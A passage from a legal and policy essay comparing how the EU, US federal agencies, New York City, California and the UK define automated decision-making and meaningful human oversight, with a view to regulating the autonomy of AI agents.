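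Firms did comply with the duty to notify. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the system a few years after it began and found that regulators in 18 countries had received notifications from 246 firms (ESMA, 2021). It also found that high-frequency trading made up about 60% of share trading by volume in 2018 and 2019. But no firm had needed authorisation solely because of high-frequency trading on its own account. Firms that fast were already members of an exchange or had direct access to one, so they needed authorisation anyway. There is therefore little evidence on whether the message-rate thresholds are set at a good level.

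ESMA also asked whether the rates were out of date. About half of respondents were broadly satisfied with the definition. Many others thought it covered too many firms. A couple wanted higher or regularly recalibrated thresholds, while some feared that adjustable thresholds would leave firms unsure whether the definition applied to them. ESMA kept the existing rates, partly because the critics wanted incompatible changes.

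The word "limited" was still open to dispute. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA anticipates that some firms will claim an exemption because a trader has to authorise orders before they go out. ESMA rejects this argument because the algorithm has still determined the price, timing or some other detail of the order. A firm is trading algorithmically if its software fills in the order and a trader clicks "approve", but not if the software only tells the trader that a share looks cheap and the trader places the order without an algorithm.

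This approach would have treated the system in *Collins* as automated despite its clickers, and it spares regulators from judging whether an approval was meaningful. It also makes the definition very broad. ESMA itself considers professional trading without algorithms an exception now. Such breadth is tolerable when the definition triggers a duty to test software and install a kill switch, but a ban on AI autonomy with the same definition would forbid almost every agent, including one that proposes a time for a dental appointment and waits for the receptionist to confirm it. ESMA's briefing is also non-binding, so a national regulator or a court could take a different view.

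### The American rule that never took effect

In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed detailed rules called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). They would have required certain automated trading firms to register, show officials their source code without a subpoena, and apply a prescribed list of risk controls to their orders. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, many hostile, and 19 more after a public meeting, all of which expressed concern. A revised version in 2016 reduced the levels of control from three to two, but critics still found it too prescriptive and too costly.

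In June 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to abandon the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects the registration requirement, access to source code and detailed list of controls. Chairman Heath Tarbert objected that Regulation AT assumed automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought it would have "frozen in time" a set of controls from 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. In his view, exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did and had their own reasons to control them.

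The CFTC proposed three general principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must report significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for those purposes.

These principles apply to every electronic order, and 96% of trading was electronic, so nobody has to define automation or decide how much a human contributed. A ban on AI autonomy can't avoid the question this way, because it forbids the lack of human control.

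It is also hard to tell whether the principles changed what exchanges did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted for them, believed all exchanges already had such controls and the proposal "merely codifies" existing practice. Tarbert warned that principles would be "toothless" unless the regulator could monitor compliance and punish failures. He thought principles could work for exchanges because the CFTC deals with exchanges constantly, examines them regularly and can revoke their licences. A new AI regulator would have to build that relationship first, and until then "reasonable" oversight might mean whatever developers were already doing.

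### Hiring software in New York City

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use some hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies to software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

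The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published two drafts before it settled what these words meant. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers an employer who uses the software's output in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other
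- to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and the applicant's CV 30% needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer needs one, although the same software is still scoring the same applicants. The rule is fairly precise, but an outsider cannot see the weights, and many employers probably never write any down.

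*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Ben Fichter, whose company audits hiring software, on employers who go further and think they are exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". The rule doesn't require the tool to replace anyone entirely, so some of these employers were probably wrong.

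A few months after the law took effect in July 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students look for evidence of compliance as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Where the students found no audit, the employer might not use such software, might have decided that a human had the main role, or might have posted an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

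Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Auditors report an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, which could mean the software was fair or that employers with worse results did not publish their audits.

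Later counts were not much higher. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Yet Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had begun to avoid the tools altogether, although the city had not taken action against anyone. The law apparently made some employers too cautious and let others carry on as before, much as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts for an uncertain standard.

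The city did little to find out which employers were which. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while state auditors who reviewed the same 32 found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department.

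The department's commissioner had already given part of the reason in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), telling the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. She also said it had not received many complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because job applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score. After the audit, the department promised to improve its procedures, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine.

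More staff would help the department check published audits, but inspectors would still struggle to prove how much weight an employer gave a score. The European message rates don't have this weakness because a separate company, the trading venue, counts the messages. A regulator of AI agents would find oversight easier to prove if it defined oversight by something that the agent's software or a cloud provider records, such as whether the reviewer opened a proposal and how long it stayed open. However, a proposal can stay open without anyone reading it, as the company with 400 agents showed.

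### Human involvement in California and Britain

California's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency to regulate "automated decisionmaking technology" without defining the term. In a November 2024 draft, the agency included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor. Businesses objected that this covered too much ordinary software. The final regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology meets this test if the business uses its output without human involvement.

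The agency then defined human involvement as requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An engineer who approves a proposal every three seconds would fail the second requirement, and the clickers in *Collins* would have failed the third because they had no button to skip a number.

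If the technology qualifies and a business uses it for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, the business must notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by adding a competent reviewer. It therefore has a reason to provide real supervision, or at least to have a written policy saying that it does. The regulations gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there are no studies yet like those from New York.

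The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relies more on an open standard. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. People affected by a significant automated decision can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

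The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had interpreted similar words before the Act. Its guidance on AI requires reviewers' involvement to be active rather than a "token gesture". Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation against other information and have the authority and competence to reject it. These requirements are similar to California's, but California's are in a binding regulation, whereas a British court may disagree with the guidance. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so they could settle a recurring dispute, such as whether approving a batch of decisions is enough, without a new Act of Parliament.

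The four tests would differ in how they treat the engineer who approved 1,200 proposals from 400 agents. The last column covers a more careful engineer, who studies each proposal along with other evidence, has the power to refuse, and rejects 90 of them.

| Test | Three seconds per proposal | Careful review, 90 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESMA's reading of MiFID II | Automated | Automated |
| New York City's rule | Automated | Depends on how much weight the engineer gives the agents' recommendations |
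| California's regulations | Automated | Not automated |
| UK Act | Probably automated | Probably not automated |

Careful engineers reliably benefit only under the Californian and British tests. Applying those tests also requires someone to find out what happened during the review, which ESMA's reading does not require.

### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the preamble explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output itself.

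This sets a minimum so low that it hardly separates one AI system from another. A chatbot that answers a single question has some independence, and so does an agent that runs a company's accounts for a month. To exclude simpler software, such as basic data processing, the guidelines rely much more on another part of the definition, the system's capacity to "infer" how to produce its outputs. They recognise that more autonomy can bring more risk and call for more oversight, but they provide no scale for measuring autonomy and no upper limit on it. This matters little for a law that regulates AI in general, but a ban on excessive autonomy would need such a limit.

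An American definition has a slightly higher minimum. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) reproduces a 2018 defence statute under which AI includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Congress didn't explain "significant", but it was mainly organising the Defense Department's work on AI, so a dispute over the word would affect a budget or an office's responsibilities and wouldn't send anyone to prison.

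The AI Act sets stricter human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or benefit claims. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act leaves the technical details to standards bodies, which missed their August 2025 deadline. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies then supply the missing content, because they must document how their systems comply and courts may have nothing else to consult. It points out that nobody has specified what a company should do if people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate and robust system. A developer will have to choose, and its choice could determine what the law means in practice.

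Companies that rely on their own interpretation of a standard take a risk, since a regulator or court may later reject it. But the first developer to write a detailed account of "meaningful oversight" would have a considerable advantage, especially if the regulator had too few experts to propose an alternative.

### Who has the last word

A regulator's definition lasts only if the courts accept it. In the EU, the Court of Justice has the final say on the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind it. In the US, after the 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and give it weight only as far as it persuades them.

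After the ruling, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a particular term, or give it discretion through words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the uncertain cases are those in which the agency has to argue that Congress implicitly authorised it to define a term. Cavello and colleagues therefore overstate the ruling when they conclude that legislators can no longer let agencies define terms.

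For example, Congress might ban running AI agents without "meaningful human oversight, as the Secretary defines it by regulation". If the Secretary required one reviewer for every fifty agents, a company challenging the rule would have to argue that this figure was unreasonable or outside the Secretary's power. If the statute said only "meaningful human oversight", the judge would choose between the Secretary's reading of "meaningful" and the company's. An agency that expects to lose such cases may write weaker rules to avoid being sued.

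Even express power has limits. A narrow power, like the one in SB 1047, may not let the agency replace compute with a better measure. If Congress instead lets the agency define dangerous autonomy however it likes, a company could argue that Congress has given away its power to make law. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument only twice, both times in 1935. It usually fails because Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though some justices want a stricter test. The Court has also begun to require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, which could include a ban on advanced AI.

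Congress can let an official help define a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances. The Court noted that Congress had limited this power, for instance by requiring the attorney general to find that a ban was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. A statute that let a department prohibit new kinds of AI agent would be legally safer with similar conditions.

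*Loper Bright* doesn't govern New York City's rule on hiring software or California's privacy regulations, because state law determines how far courts defer to those agencies. It does give congressional drafters a reason to put more detail in the statute. If Congress specifies that an approval doesn't count when the reviewer had no power to refuse, an agency can't lose a case over whether "meaningful" review requires that power.

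Leaving out details can also reduce political support for a bill. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the meaning of "high-impact" systems largely to later regulations. Critics complained that they could not judge a law whose rules had not been written, and the bill died in 2025.

However, a detailed statute is harder to update. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Officials could at least change the threshold by regulation. If Congress wrote a ratio of fifty agents per reviewer into a statute, it would have to pass a new law each time the agents got faster.
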